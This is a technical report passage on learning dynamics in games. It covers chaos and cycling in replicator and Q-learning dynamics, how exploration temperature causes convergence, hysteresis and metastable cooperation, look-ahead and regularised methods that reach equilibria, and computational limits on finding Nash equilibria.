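Learners can also become chaotic with infinitely small steps if the game has enough dimensions. In rock-paper-scissors, each player has two free probabilities because the third follows from them, so the joint state has four dimensions, compared with two in Matching Pennies. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) credits Sato, Akiyama and Farmer with showing that replicator dynamics can be chaotic in zero-sum games as simple as rock-paper-scissors. The conservation law from the previous section still applies, so this chaos has no attractor. A path keeps returning close to where it began, but paths that start near it separate from it along the way, so recurrence doesn't make the learners predictable.

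Finite steps add a second mechanism, which Cheung and Piliouras used to prove chaos in zero-sum games, a result that Andrade and colleagues cite. In continuous time, a cloud of nearby starting points keeps its volume in the space of scores, but with finite steps its volume grows. Matching Pennies shows the effect. If x and y are the players' probabilities of heads and both use multiplicative weights with step size η, each update multiplies the area of a small cloud, measured in log-odds, by

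1 + 16η²x(1 − x)y(1 − y)

At the equilibrium, the area of a cloud of starting points grows by a factor of 1 + η² each round. With η = 0.1, the area grows by 1% a round and doubles in about 70 rounds. If the area keeps growing exponentially, the cloud's width must also grow exponentially, so some pairs of starting points must separate at an exponential rate.

The growth slows near the edges, where the factor approaches 1, and the argument holds only if the learners stay away from them. The log-odds can also drift without limit, so the argument establishes sensitivity to the starting point rather than chaos within a bounded region. A large gap in log-odds may not matter in practice, since values of 10 and 20 both mean showing heads more than 99.99% of the time.

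### How common is chaos?

The examples so far show that chaos is possible. To find out how common it is, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated random two-player games with 50 moves per player, which gives a state with 98 dimensions. They drew the payoffs from a normal distribution and used a parameter Γ (gamma) to set the correlation between the two players' payoffs. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, and at Γ = 0 the payoffs are unrelated.

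The players used a form of experience-weighted attraction, a rule that economists have fitted to the behaviour of people in experiments. Each player keeps a score Q for every move i and updates it after each step:

Qᵢ ← (1 − α)Qᵢ + payoff of move i

The player then uses move i with probability proportional to e^(βQᵢ). A larger β makes the player favour high-scoring moves more strongly, and α determines how fast old payoffs fade. With α = 0.01, a payoff from 100 steps ago has about 37% of its original weight. With α = 0, old payoffs keep their full weight, and the rule is multiplicative weights.

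Galla and Farmer ran this rule with β = 0.01 over a grid of α and Γ values and measured the Lyapunov exponents. Play tended to settle when the game was close to zero-sum and memory was short. It tended to cycle or become chaotic when payoffs were unrelated and memory was long. The chaotic attractors had the highest dimension when memory was long and payoffs were moderately opposed, at Γ ≈ −0.6, and Galla and Farmer said they did not know why. In the most complex case shown, a move could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods and then suddenly become very likely. Some runs followed a complicated path for a long time before collapsing to a fixed point, so even a long record of irregular play didn't prove that the attractor was chaotic.

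Galla and Farmer plotted the typical dimension of the attractor at each setting, averaged over ten or more games, so these results do not give the percentage of games that are chaotic. Learning can also settle without reaching a Nash equilibrium. When α is above zero, the resting point gives each move a probability proportional to e raised to β/α times its payoff, so worse moves keep some probability. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) reports that forgetting can also stabilise the road game.

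*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2016) extends the survey to more players, again with normally distributed payoffs and a special case of experience-weighted attraction. Complex dynamics became more likely as the number of players increased. They took the form of limit cycles and chaos in competitive games, and of many different fixed points in cooperative ones. Longer memory and a stronger preference for high-scoring moves both made complex behaviour more likely. Exploration has the opposite effect. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) proves that enough exploration makes a smooth form of Q-learning converge in any game, although the amount it proves sufficient rises with the number of players.

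In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017), Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer looked for the cause in the games themselves. They assumed that each player plays the best reply to the opponent's last move, and counted how often this leads to a cycle. Cycles became dominant as the number of available moves grew and as the players' payoffs became more opposed. The presence of cycles also predicted when six learning rules supported by human experiments would fail to converge.

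Both effects are strong even in small games. In a game with two moves per player and unrelated random payoffs, the best replies can form 16 equally likely patterns. Two of these are cycles like the one in Matching Pennies, so 12.5% of such games have a cycle. If the random game is zero-sum, the proportion is one third. With ten moves per player, only about one random zero-sum game in 9,200 has a pure equilibrium. In the rest, players who keep switching to their best reply will never settle on fixed moves.

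Whether learning converges also depends on the order in which players move. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, proved that when players take turns in a fixed order, best replies lead to a pure equilibrium in a vanishingly small fraction of large games. When the order is random, they reach one in almost all large games that have one. The difference appears only with three or more players. With two, a player who moves twice in a row has nothing to change the second time, so a random order produces the same sequence of strategies as taking turns. With more players, an estimate of how often learning fails can depend heavily on the order of moves it assumes.

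### How far random games resemble real ones

Galla and Farmer argue that any particular game is a possible draw from their random distribution, so an analyst can estimate its behaviour from its place on their stability diagram. That inference is weak for games with structure. When payoffs are drawn independently, the success of one move doesn't help predict the success of similar moves, but in real tasks, similar prices or neighbouring routes tend to earn similar amounts. The road game requires exact relations between its payoffs, and independently drawn payoffs have zero probability of satisfying them. Designers also choose payoffs deliberately, and may choose ones that make learning stable.

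The learners in these surveys are simplified too. Galla and Farmer assumed that players see the exact expected payoff of every move, including moves they didn't play, as if they played an unlimited number of rounds between updates. Their players also face the same one-shot game each time, so a policy has no changing states to respond to.

Galla and Farmer cite experiments with people as evidence that real learning might be chaotic. Pooled estimates of the ratio α/β were about 0.03, which could fall within the chaotic region for games that are not zero-sum. But the estimates varied considerably between games, and the participants had only a few moves to choose from. The surveys are good evidence that more moves, more players and longer memory push learners towards instability, but they do not provide a rate of chaos that anyone could apply to deployed AI systems.

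### Adjusting the learning rate

Large steps destabilise the road game, so learners might avoid chaos by adjusting their step size as they learn. An earlier method called Win or Learn Fast stabilises games with two players and two actions by making a player learn faster when it is losing. But each player must already know an equilibrium strategy, which limits the method to small games.

*Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) tests a related idea on the two roads. Drivers compare the roads' average delays so far, giving more weight to rounds with a higher learning rate. They take smaller steps if one road has clearly been better, and larger steps to explore if the roads look about equal. The paper proves that Li–Yorke chaos occurs for every b other than 0.5 if the smallest permitted step is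 large enough.

The proof also shows why adapting the learning rate doesn't help here. Average traffic approaches the equilibrium while actual traffic keeps jumping, so in the long run the two roads look equally good. The drivers respond by raising the learning rate towards the value they use for evenly matched roads, and the system eventually behaves like the original one with a high fixed rate. The theorem doesn't cover rates that fall below the stability threshold, and because it concerns Li–Yorke chaos, it doesn't establish how a typical run behaves.

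A stable equilibrium doesn't rule out chaos either. Metaxas and Sapsis add a risk of accidents on one road, which drivers estimate from experience and update gradually. For some settings, a stable equilibrium and a chaotic attractor coexist. Drivers who start elsewhere may never reach the equilibrium, but those who start near it return after a small disturbance, so a test that only disturbed the system slightly from equilibrium would miss the chaos.

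### Agents that remember

Many real agents have past actions to respond to, unlike learners in one-shot games. In *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium*, Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2023) let the players of repeated Matching Pennies condition their choice on the previous round. That round has four possible outcomes, so each player has four probabilities of showing heads instead of one. They proved that the only equilibrium is still to show heads half the time, whatever happened in the previous round.

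Memory nevertheless changes how the players learn. Very close to the equilibrium, each of the four pairs of probabilities circles independently, much as in the game without memory. Further out, the pairs affect one another, and the players spiral away from the equilibrium. Finite steps would push them outwards anyway, but step size is not the only cause, because Fujimoto and colleagues also saw the spiral when they solved the continuous-time equations with an accurate numerical method.

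In the simulations, the players approached a heteroclinic cycle, which is a loop that connects several resting points. They stayed near one extreme combination of strategies, then moved quickly to the next and stayed there for longer. Fujimoto and colleagues note that in general even the time averages fail to converge on such a cycle. If each stay lasts twice as long as the one before, for example, the latest stay always makes up about half of the history, so the average keeps shifting towards the latest combination. The guarantee that still held in the road game is therefore lost.

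Small differences at the start also mattered. In one pair of runs, every probability started at 0.8, except for one that started at 0.801 in the second run. The runs looked alike until about time 320 and were completely different by about time 420. Simulations with longer memories and more actions also moved away from equilibrium. Fujimoto and colleagues observed these results in particular runs and did not prove that the dynamics are chaotic or that every such game leads to a heteroclinic cycle.

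### No general classification

A theory that lists all the possible behaviours is very unlikely, because the theorem by Andrade and colleagues shows that replicator dynamics in matrix games can approximate essentially any smooth dynamical system. Their proof first approximates the target system with an ecological model of competing species, in which each species' growth rate is a generalised polynomial in the population sizes. Treating each term of the polynomials as an extra species turns this into a model with linear growth rates, which is equivalent to replicator dynamics in a larger game. The approximation can be as close as desired over any chosen period.

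Both players in the resulting game have the same payoff matrix and start from the same strategy, so the complexity doesn't require an elaborate setting. Andrade and colleagues compare the argument to a reduction in computer science, where proving that a restricted problem is hard means every broader version is at least as hard. Nobody has a complete theory of smooth dynamical systems, and a complete theory of learning in games would have to include one.

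The theorem concerns games constructed to imitate a given system, often with many more actions than that system has variables. It does not show how often such games arise, and it does not rule out strong results about narrower classes, such as potential games with small steps.

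## Exploration, noise and sudden shifts

Exploration can stop learners from cycling or becoming chaotic, but it also changes where they settle. Even a small change in how much they explore can move the whole group to a different outcome.

### The equation for Boltzmann Q-learning

Under Boltzmann exploration, an agent plays action i with probability proportional to e^(Qᵢ/T), where Qᵢ is its estimate of that action's value. The temperature T sets the amount of exploration. The agent chooses almost uniformly at random when T is high, and almost always takes the action with the highest estimate when T is close to zero.

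Suppose that after every round the agent moves the estimate for each action a fraction α of the way towards what that action would have earned. If α is small, the probability xᵢ of action i follows

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(rᵢ − r̄) + T Σⱼ xⱼ ln(xⱼ/xᵢ)]

where rᵢ is the expected payoff of action i against the other agents' current policies, r̄ is the agent's average payoff, and one unit of time is T/α rounds. Without the last term, this is the replicator equation. The last term comes from the entropy of the agent's policy. It makes rare actions more probable and common ones less so.

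With two actions, the equation is simpler in terms of the log-odds z = ln(x/(1 − x)) of the first action:

dz/dt = (payoff advantage of the first action) − Tz

The payoff advantage pushes the log-odds away from zero, and exploration pulls them back. The agent's strategy stops changing when the two balance. For any number of actions, this happens when xᵢ is proportional to e^(rᵢ/T). A joint strategy that satisfies this condition for every agent is a quantal response equilibrium.

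At a quantal response equilibrium, unlike at a Nash equilibrium, agents also play actions that are not best responses, but they play an action less often the lower its expected payoff. The two equilibria can coincide, as in Matching Pennies, where both players mix evenly, but they usually differ. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Beyond Strict Competition*, show that if all agents use the same T and have at most n actions, no agent can gain more than T ln n by deviating from a quantal response equilibrium. With ten actions and T = 0.1, the limit is 0.23.

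### Two conventions

Consider two agents who each choose between two actions and earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the partner plays the first action with probability y, that action has an advantage of 2y − 1. Even mixing is therefore a fixed point at every temperature, but it isn't always stable. Close to it, 2y − 1 is about half the partner's log-odds, so if both agents lean the same way by z, the lean changes at the rate

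dz/dt = (½ − T)z

Above T = 0.5, any lean toward one action dies out, and the only fixed point is for the agents to play both actions equally often. Below 0.5, a lean grows until the agents reach one of two stable conventions. They play the first action either 62% or 38% of the time at T = 0.49, about 85.5% or 14.5% at T = 0.4, and 99.3% or 0.7% at T = 0.2. If the temperature were slowly lowered from 0.6, nothing would change until it passed 0.5. After that, a tiny accidental lean would determine which convention the agents adopted.

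The conventions are stable but are not Nash equilibria. At T = 0.4, each agent earns 0.752 a round and could earn 0.855 by always playing the more common action, so exploitability is about 0.21.

Learning also slows down near the threshold. With α = 0.01, a small lean takes about 400 rounds to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) at T = 0.4, but about 4,900 rounds at T = 0.49. A developer who stopped after 1,000 rounds at T = 0.49 could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agents had settled on even mixing.

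### Raising exploration and lowering it again

When the two conventions have different payoffs, agents can jump from one to the other and stay there after the temperature returns to its old value. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) demonstrates this with a Stag Hunt, where two hunters each choose stag or hare. Both get 3 if they hunt stag together and 1.5 if they both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 2.

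If the partner hunts stag with probability p, stag has an advantage of 2.5p − 1.5, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.6. The fixed points at which both hunters use the same p satisfy

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (2.5p − 1.5)/T

At low temperatures, this equation has a solution close to 1, another close to 0, and an unstable one in between. As T increases, the upper solution falls and the unstable one rises until they meet at T ≈ 0.363, where p is about 0.82, and both disappear. Only the solution near 0, where the agents mostly hunt hare, remains, so the probability of hunting stag drops from about 82% to 2%. The table shows two agents who start by hunting stag as T rises slowly from 0.2 to 0.4 and then falls again.

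| Temperature | Probability of stag while T rises | Probability of stag while T falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.06% |
| 0.3 | 94.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.36 | 85% | 1.7% |
| 0.4 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The agents each receive about 2.97 per round at the start and about 1.5 at the end, although the game and temperature are the same at both points. This dependence on past settings is called hysteresis. To predict the outcome, an analyst needs to know the whole exploration schedule, not just its final value.

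Leonardos and Piliouras found that one agent's exploration can be enough to cause the switch. In two-action coordination games where the agents' interests align, enough exploration leads them to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action has the higher expected payoff against a partner who chooses at random. In the Stag Hunt, that action is hare, with an expected payoff of 1.75 compared with 1.5 for stag. In other games the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the better one, so exploration moves agents from a bad convention to a better one. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that both the gain and the loss from exploring can be arbitrarily large, depending on the game. When the agents prefer different conventions, the result also depends on when and how strongly each of them explores.

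### How much exploration guarantees convergence?

A single fixed point that attracts every starting point rules out both cycles and hysteresis. The theorem by Hussain and colleagues mentioned in the previous section guarantees such a point, a unique quantal response equilibrium, in any game with N agents if every agent's temperature satisfies

T > δ(N − 1)

Here δ is the most that one agent's payoff for an action can change when one other agent switches actions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the matching game, δ is 1 and N is 2, so the theorem requires T above 1, whereas 0.5 is enough.

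The required temperature can become impractical in large groups. With δ = 1 and 101 agents, it is 100. At that temperature, an agent choosing between two actions would pick the better one only 52.5% of the time, even if that action's reward were 10 higher.

This formula allows every agent to affect every other. In many systems each agent deals with only a few neighbours, and the requirement is then weaker. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, studied networks in which each agent plays a separate two-player game with every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. They proved convergence if

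T > ½ × (interaction strength) × (largest number of neighbours)

The interaction strength of a pair is the norm of the sum of one agent's payoff matrix and the transpose of the other's. The norm measures how much a matrix can stretch a vector. The formula uses the largest interaction strength over all linked pairs. In the matching game the strength is 2. If the agents form a ring, each has two neighbours, so any T above 2 is enough, however many agents there are. If every agent plays every other, the required T again grows with the number of agents. When every pair plays a zero-sum game, the two matrices cancel, so any positive T is enough.

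*Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to random networks in which all linked pairs play the same game. Denser networks needed more exploration to converge. In sparse networks, simulated learners converged with little exploration even when there were 200 agents, whereas the earlier survey by Sanders, Farmer and Galla had reported failures with as few as five agents who all affected one another. A designer who can limit the number of links, for example by shortening the communication range of a robot swarm, could do that instead of increasing exploration.

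These theorems cover the worst case. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) instead estimates typical behaviour by averaging over random payoffs. Learning needed little exploration to be stable when games were close to zero-sum, and more as they moved away from it. Stability again depended on the number of neighbours, not the total number of agents. The calculation is exact only in the limit of infinitely many actions, but experiments with finite games agreed with its predictions.

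Exploration can limit how far agents' strategies move even if they never converge. *Beyond Strict Competition* proves this for games that are nearly zero-sum, meaning that each agent's gain from any change of strategy differs by less than d from its gain in some zero-sum network game. For N agents with exploration rate T, the total KL divergence of their strategies from the zero-sum game's quantal response equilibrium eventually falls to Nd/T or less. In a version of Matching Pennies with payoffs altered so slightly that d = 0.001, two players using T = 0.1 would each end up showing heads between about 40% and 60% of the time. With d = 0.01, the range widens to between 21% and 79%, so the bound is useful only for small departures from zero-sum play.

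### The cost in reward

In the matching game, agents at T = 1 mix evenly and earn 0.5 each per round, while agents at T = 0.2 earn about 0.99. Exploring enough to guarantee a unique outcome therefore roughly halves their reward.

Hussain and colleagues measured how exploration affects total reward in 35 randomly generated games with five players and five actions per player, and repeated the test with seven players. On average, total reward fell as the exploration rate T rose, although not in every game. In a three-agent version of Matching Pennies, the agents earned more while they were still cycling than after exploration had made their strategies settle.

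They also proved that cycling learners can do at least as well as they would at an equilibrium. The theorem applies to networks of two-player games in which every agent's regret per round vanishes and the time-averaged strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. An agent with no regret earns at least as much as it would have earned by using its own average strategy throughout. Because each agent's payoff is a sum over two-player games, that amount equals its payoff when everyone uses their average strategies, which is the equilibrium payoff. Adding up these payoffs over all agents gives the result. The theorem concerns long-run totals, so play can still be bad for everyone at a particular moment.

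The theorem doesn't cover the two-road example from the previous section, where cycling hurt the drivers, because their regret did not vanish. Suppressing cycles can help or hurt the agents, depending on the game, and their combined reward may not reflect the interests of anyone outside the group.

### Taking chance out of the equations

The equation above is deterministic, but real agents learn from sampled rewards. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) describes a deterministic limit that Barfuss and two other colleagues derived in 2019 for games with several states. The agents keep their policies fixed for K rounds, average what they observed, then update. As K grows, the averages approach their expected values and the randomness disappears. Barfuss later found that the limit matched simulations when K was between about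 1,000 and 10,000, but not when it was much smaller. With a single state, the limit is the equation above in discrete steps.

In *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, Geng, Barfuss and Chen model the change in an agent's Q-values as an average drift plus a noise term, and derive how the distribution of Q-values across a large population changes. When the learning rate is small, the states of the environment reach their long-run frequencies quickly while the Q-values move slowly, so an analyst can treat policies as nearly constant when calculating how often each state occurs.

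### Cycles that noise keeps going

Noise can do more than blur the path that the noiseless equations predict. Near the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, the log-odds z₁ and z₂ of Row and Column follow

dz₁/dt = z₂ − Tz₁,  dz₂/dt = −z₁ − Tz₂

The terms in T, which come from exploration, act as friction on the rotation, so every cycle dies out.

When the players learn from single rounds, they compare what heads and tails would each have earned against the side the opponent actually showed. The difference is always 2 or −2, even when the opponent plays a fair coin and the true advantage is zero. With α = 0.001 and T = 0.1, a lap lasts about 630 rounds. Without noise, a cycle would shrink to 55% of its size in one lap and to about 0.3% in ten. But the noise keeps restarting the rotation before it dies out, so the players continue to swing around the equilibrium, and their probability of heads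 typically deviates from it by about 11 percentage points.

In this example the typical deviation is roughly √(2α)/(4T), so cutting the learning rate to a quarter only halves it. Halving the temperature doubles it, because there is less friction and each sampled payoff has more effect on the policy. The swings are irregular in size and timing, unlike those of a limit cycle. The players would settle if the noise were turned off, but an observer might conclude from the swings that the equilibrium was unstable.

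### Cooperation that does not last

The standard equation also leaves out that ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action the agent played, so the estimate for a rare action can stay wrong for a long time. Goll and colleagues show that the equation instead describes two variants of the algorithm: the batch version with many rounds between updates, and frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which compensates by taking larger steps for rarer actions.

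The difference matters even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Using the payoffs from the start of this report with T = 1 and α = 0.01, Goll and colleagues found that, for any discount factor γ, the standard equation predicts a single stable outcome, which the agents reach within a few hundred steps and in which both cooperate about 23% of the time. In one run of actual Q-learning with γ = 0.8, however, the agents started by cooperating with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, then moved to almost complete cooperation and stayed there for about two million rounds. Cooperation then collapsed, and after another long pause the agents began to oscillate indefinitely.

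The long phase of cooperation is metastable: it looks stable but eventually ends. A pair that always cooperates earns 3 a round, which gives cooperation a Q-value of 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Defecting once against a cooperator is worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, so both agents would switch if their estimates were accurate. But if an agent's estimate for defection is only 3, at T = 1 it defects about once in 163,000 rounds, and each time the estimate rises by only 1% of the remaining error, or 0.14 at first. Closing the gap takes over a million rounds on average. Goll and colleagues saw no such phases when they started the estimates around 25, the highest possible return, which makes agents try every action early on.

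The oscillations that follow have a related cause. Goll and colleagues built a deterministic model that updates each estimate in proportion to how often the agent plays that action. The model's fixed point is still at 23% cooperation, but at T = 1 it is stable only when γ is below about 0.75. Above that value, a limit cycle surrounds the fixed point, and any initial difference between the agents leads them to the cycle. When one agent starts to cooperate more, its partner's estimate for defection rises quickly, because the partner defects often, while the partner's estimate for cooperation lags behind. The partner therefore almost stops cooperating. This makes defection less profitable for the first agent, which cooperates even more, until the partner's estimate for cooperation catches up and the two swap roles.

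### Why a flat reward curve is not enough

During the two million rounds of cooperation, each agent earns close to 3 per round, and both the reward curve and the policies look flat. Almost nothing changes except the estimated value of defection, which rises in rare, small steps. Goll and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring all the variables that learning changes, including the Q-values of actions that agents hardly ever play.

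Training for longer is an unreliable way to check whether a phase is temporary, because the average wait for a single defection grows exponentially with the gap between the estimates divided by the temperature T. With a gap of 12, halving T from 1 to 0.5 lengthens that wait from 163,000 rounds to about 26 billion. Developers often lower exploration towards the end of training, which can make a temporary phase last longer than any feasible run.

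A more direct check is to make an agent play its neglected actions and let it learn from the results. In the example above, about 200 forced defections against a cooperating partner would raise the estimate from 3 to 15, and the agent would no longer prefer to cooperate. The check is harder in larger environments, where the neglected behaviour may be a long sequence of actions that nobody thinks to force.

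## Whether any learning rule can reach equilibrium in every game

Exploration can stop agents from circling, but it usually leaves them some distance from a Nash equilibrium. Other changes to the learning rule let them reach one in two-player zero-sum games. Nobody has found a practical rule that reaches equilibrium in every game, and results from topology and computer science suggest that none may exist.

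### Looking one step ahead

Two gradient learners in Matching Pennies spiral away from the equilibrium. With a step size of 0.05, each update multiplies their squared distance from it by 1.04. The extragradient method, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, makes them spiral inwards. Each player takes a trial step, measures its gradient at the trial point, then returns to its starting point and takes the real step using that gradient.

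Suppose Row leans towards heads by a = 0.1 while Column plays a fair coin, so b = 0. Row's gradient is 4b = 0 and Column's is −4a = −0.4. A plain update with step size 0.05 moves (a, b) to (0.1, −0.02), which raises the squared distance to the equilibrium at (0, 0) from 0.01 to 0.0104. The extragradient method uses this new point only to compute gradients, then applies them from the original point. Column leans towards tails at the new point, so Row's gradient there is −0.08, and the actual step moves (a, b) to (0.096, −0.02). This lowers the squared distance to about 0.0096.

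For a step size of η, each extragradient update multiplies the squared distance by

1 − 16η² + 256η⁴

With η = 0.05 this is about 0.96. The players halve their distance from the equilibrium in about 35 steps, the same number plain gradient learners take to double it. The trial point is further round the circle, where the direction of travel has turned. Following that direction from their original position moves the players inwards by about 4% of their distance from the centre. Moving in a straight line still takes them outwards by about 2%, so they end up about 2% closer.

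The step size must be below 0.25, or the players overshoot and spiral outwards again. Very small steps work, but slowly. At a step size of 0.005, the players take about 3,500 steps to halve their distance from equilibrium. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the trial point merges with the starting point, and the players circle the equilibrium without getting closer.

Extragradient learners measure two gradients per update. Optimistic learners measure only one and use the previous gradient to predict the next, so they move along twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In Matching Pennies with η = 0.05, this also multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by about 0.96 per update once the learners have settled into the spiral.

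*Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) adds the look-ahead step to mirror descent, a family of methods that includes gradient learning and multiplicative weights. The paper reports that the modified learners converge in finite zero-sum games where the plain ones don't, and that the extra step removed cycling when two neural networks competed, one generating data and the other trying to detect it. *On the modes of convergence of Stochastic Optimistic Mirror Descent* (2019) corrected the statements of the paper's theoretical claims.

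### How far the proofs reach

Most of these guarantees concern monotone games. A game is monotone if the symmetric part of the Jacobian introduced earlier never pushes learning paths apart, although the antisymmetric part may rotate them. Two-player zero-sum games between mixed strategies are monotone. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (2022) proves that in monotone problems the current strategies of extragradient and optimistic gradient learners approach equilibrium at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of steps. No faster rate holds for all monotone problems, so in the worst case a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many steps.

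Learning can converge much faster in some games, at a geometric rate like that in the Matching Pennies example. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) extends such a rate beyond zero-sum games to harmonic games. In the basic form of a harmonic game, if we take any combination of actions and add up what each player would gain or lose by switching alone to each of their other actions, the total across all players is zero.

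Learners that receive only the payoff of the action they took converge more slowly. For a class of two-player zero-sum problems, *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) gives a method whose error shrinks roughly as one over the fourth root of the number of rounds. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

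### Pulling agents towards a reference policy

Another way to stop the circling is to add friction, as exploration does, and then remove the bias that friction causes. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, change the rewards so that each agent pays for departing from a reference policy. If an agent takes an action with probability π and the reference policy gives it probability μ, the agent's reward falls by τ ln(π/μ), where τ (tau) sets the strength of the pull. The opponent receives the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. For two actions, FTRL with an entropy regularizer then changes the log-odds z at the rate

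dz/dt = (payoff advantage of the first action) − τ(z − z_ref)

where z_ref is the log-odds under the reference policy. If the reference is uniform, z_ref is zero, and this is the equation for Boltzmann exploration with temperature τ. The learners converge exponentially fast, but to the equilibrium of the altered game. A stronger pull gets them there sooner and usually shifts that equilibrium further from the original one.

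Perolat and colleagues remove the shift by moving the reference. Once the agents have solved the altered game, their solution becomes the new reference, and they solve the game again. The effect is easy to calculate for a lopsided version of Matching Pennies that Perolat and colleagues use as an illustration. Row receives 1 if both players choose their first action, 10 if both choose their second and −1 otherwise, and Column receives the opposite. At the Nash equilibrium, both choose their first action 84.6% of the time. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference at the start, the solutions are:

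| Times solved | Row's first action | Column's first action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 67.5% | 90.2% |
| 2 | 83.5% | 91.5% |
| 3 | 87.9% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 86.9% | 83.9% |
| 5 | 84.9% | 83.4% |
| 6 | 84.2% | 84.2% |

If the agents had stopped after the first solution, as they would with a fixed reference, exploitability would have been about 0.45. Later solutions still circle the equilibrium a little, but the total KL divergence from it falls each time.

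The proof covers monotone games with several moves and hidden information, such as two-player poker, and networks of agents who play zero-sum games with one another. It assumes continuous time and an exact solution each time before the reference changes. It also requires every equilibrium to give each action a positive probability, although Perolat and colleagues conjecture that this condition is unnecessary. They show that without the changed rewards, FTRL learners in such games keep returning near their starting points, as they do in one-shot games.

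Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, developed, puts the pull into the learning rule and leaves the rewards alone. At each update, the agent chooses the policy that maximises

expected payoff − τ × KL(new policy, reference) − (1/η) × KL(new policy, current policy)

The reference, or magnet, keeps the agent from drifting, and the last term limits how far it moves in one update. With a fixed uniform magnet, Sokota and colleagues proved geometric convergence to a quantal response equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if η is at most τ/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. In Matching Pennies, where L is 1, setting τ = η = 0.1 shrinks the KL divergence from the equilibrium by about 1% per update, so it halves in about 70 updates. The same result holds for games with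 several moves if the algorithm represents policies in sequence form.

Sokota and colleagues also let the magnet trail behind the current policy, or weakened its pull over time. In small poker and board games, both variants approached Nash equilibria about as fast as a standard game-solving algorithm, or faster. That evidence is purely experimental, and *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses a fixed magnet in a method for games with hidden information, reports that no convergence proof is known for either variant.

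### Three players can defeat both methods

Neither remedy works reliably outside the classes covered by the proofs. In a three-player version of Matching Pennies, the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. Their payoffs are 4ab, 4bc and −4ca, where a, b and c are the differences between each player's probability of heads and one half. The only equilibrium is for all three to flip fair coins.

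In this game, gradient learners spiral outwards even with infinitely small steps. With η = 0.05, each plain gradient update eventually multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.24. Looking ahead lowers the factor only to 1.21, because it corrects the error from moving in a straight line, while most of the outward movement comes from the players' incentives.

A pull of strength τ = 2 towards a reference strategy of 50/50 play stabilises the players, but only because that reference is the equilibrium. If the reference starts slightly away from equilibrium and moves to each new solution, its squared distance from equilibrium in log-odds eventually grows by about a third with every move. In two-player Matching Pennies, the same procedure reduces that distance by a fifth each time.

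### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

Most of the learning rules in this report are uncoupled, which means that each player's updates depend on its own payoffs and the other players' actions, but not on the other players' payoffs. This restriction is realistic because an agent usually can't see another agent's reward function.

Mixed equilibria are hard to learn because a player's equilibrium probabilities depend on its opponent's payoffs. In Matching Pennies, Row's probabilities have to make Column indifferent between heads and tails. Suppose Column wins 3 instead of 1 when it shows tails against Row's heads, and the other payoffs stay the same. In equilibrium, Row must then show heads one time in three instead of half the time, although its own payoffs haven't changed. An uncoupled learner has to discover this from Column's behaviour, which is changing too.

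Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no rule in a broad class of smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rules leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if the way each player adjusts their strategy doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. The convergence results for two-player zero-sum games are consistent with this theorem because each player's payoffs in those games determine the opponent's.

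### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Even if the players knew one another's payoffs, they would still have to find an equilibrium. One sure method is to try every combination of action sets that the players might use and solve a system of linear equations for each. With 50 actions per player, there are about 10³⁰ combinations.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but for which no known method finds one quickly in every case. An efficient general method for finding Nash equilibria would also solve every other problem in PPAD efficiently. This would mean that P = PPAD, which computer scientists doubt.

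The hardness of computing equilibria also limits learning rules, because a computer can simulate the learners. If a rule took little computation per step and always reached equilibrium in a reasonable number of steps, simulating it would be an efficient way to find equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras note in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) that the problem stays PPAD-hard for approximate equilibria if the permitted error shrinks suitably as games grow. So unless P = PPAD, any deterministic rule that takes little computation per step must, in some games, either fail to reach equilibrium or take too many steps, possibly exponentially many in the size of the game.

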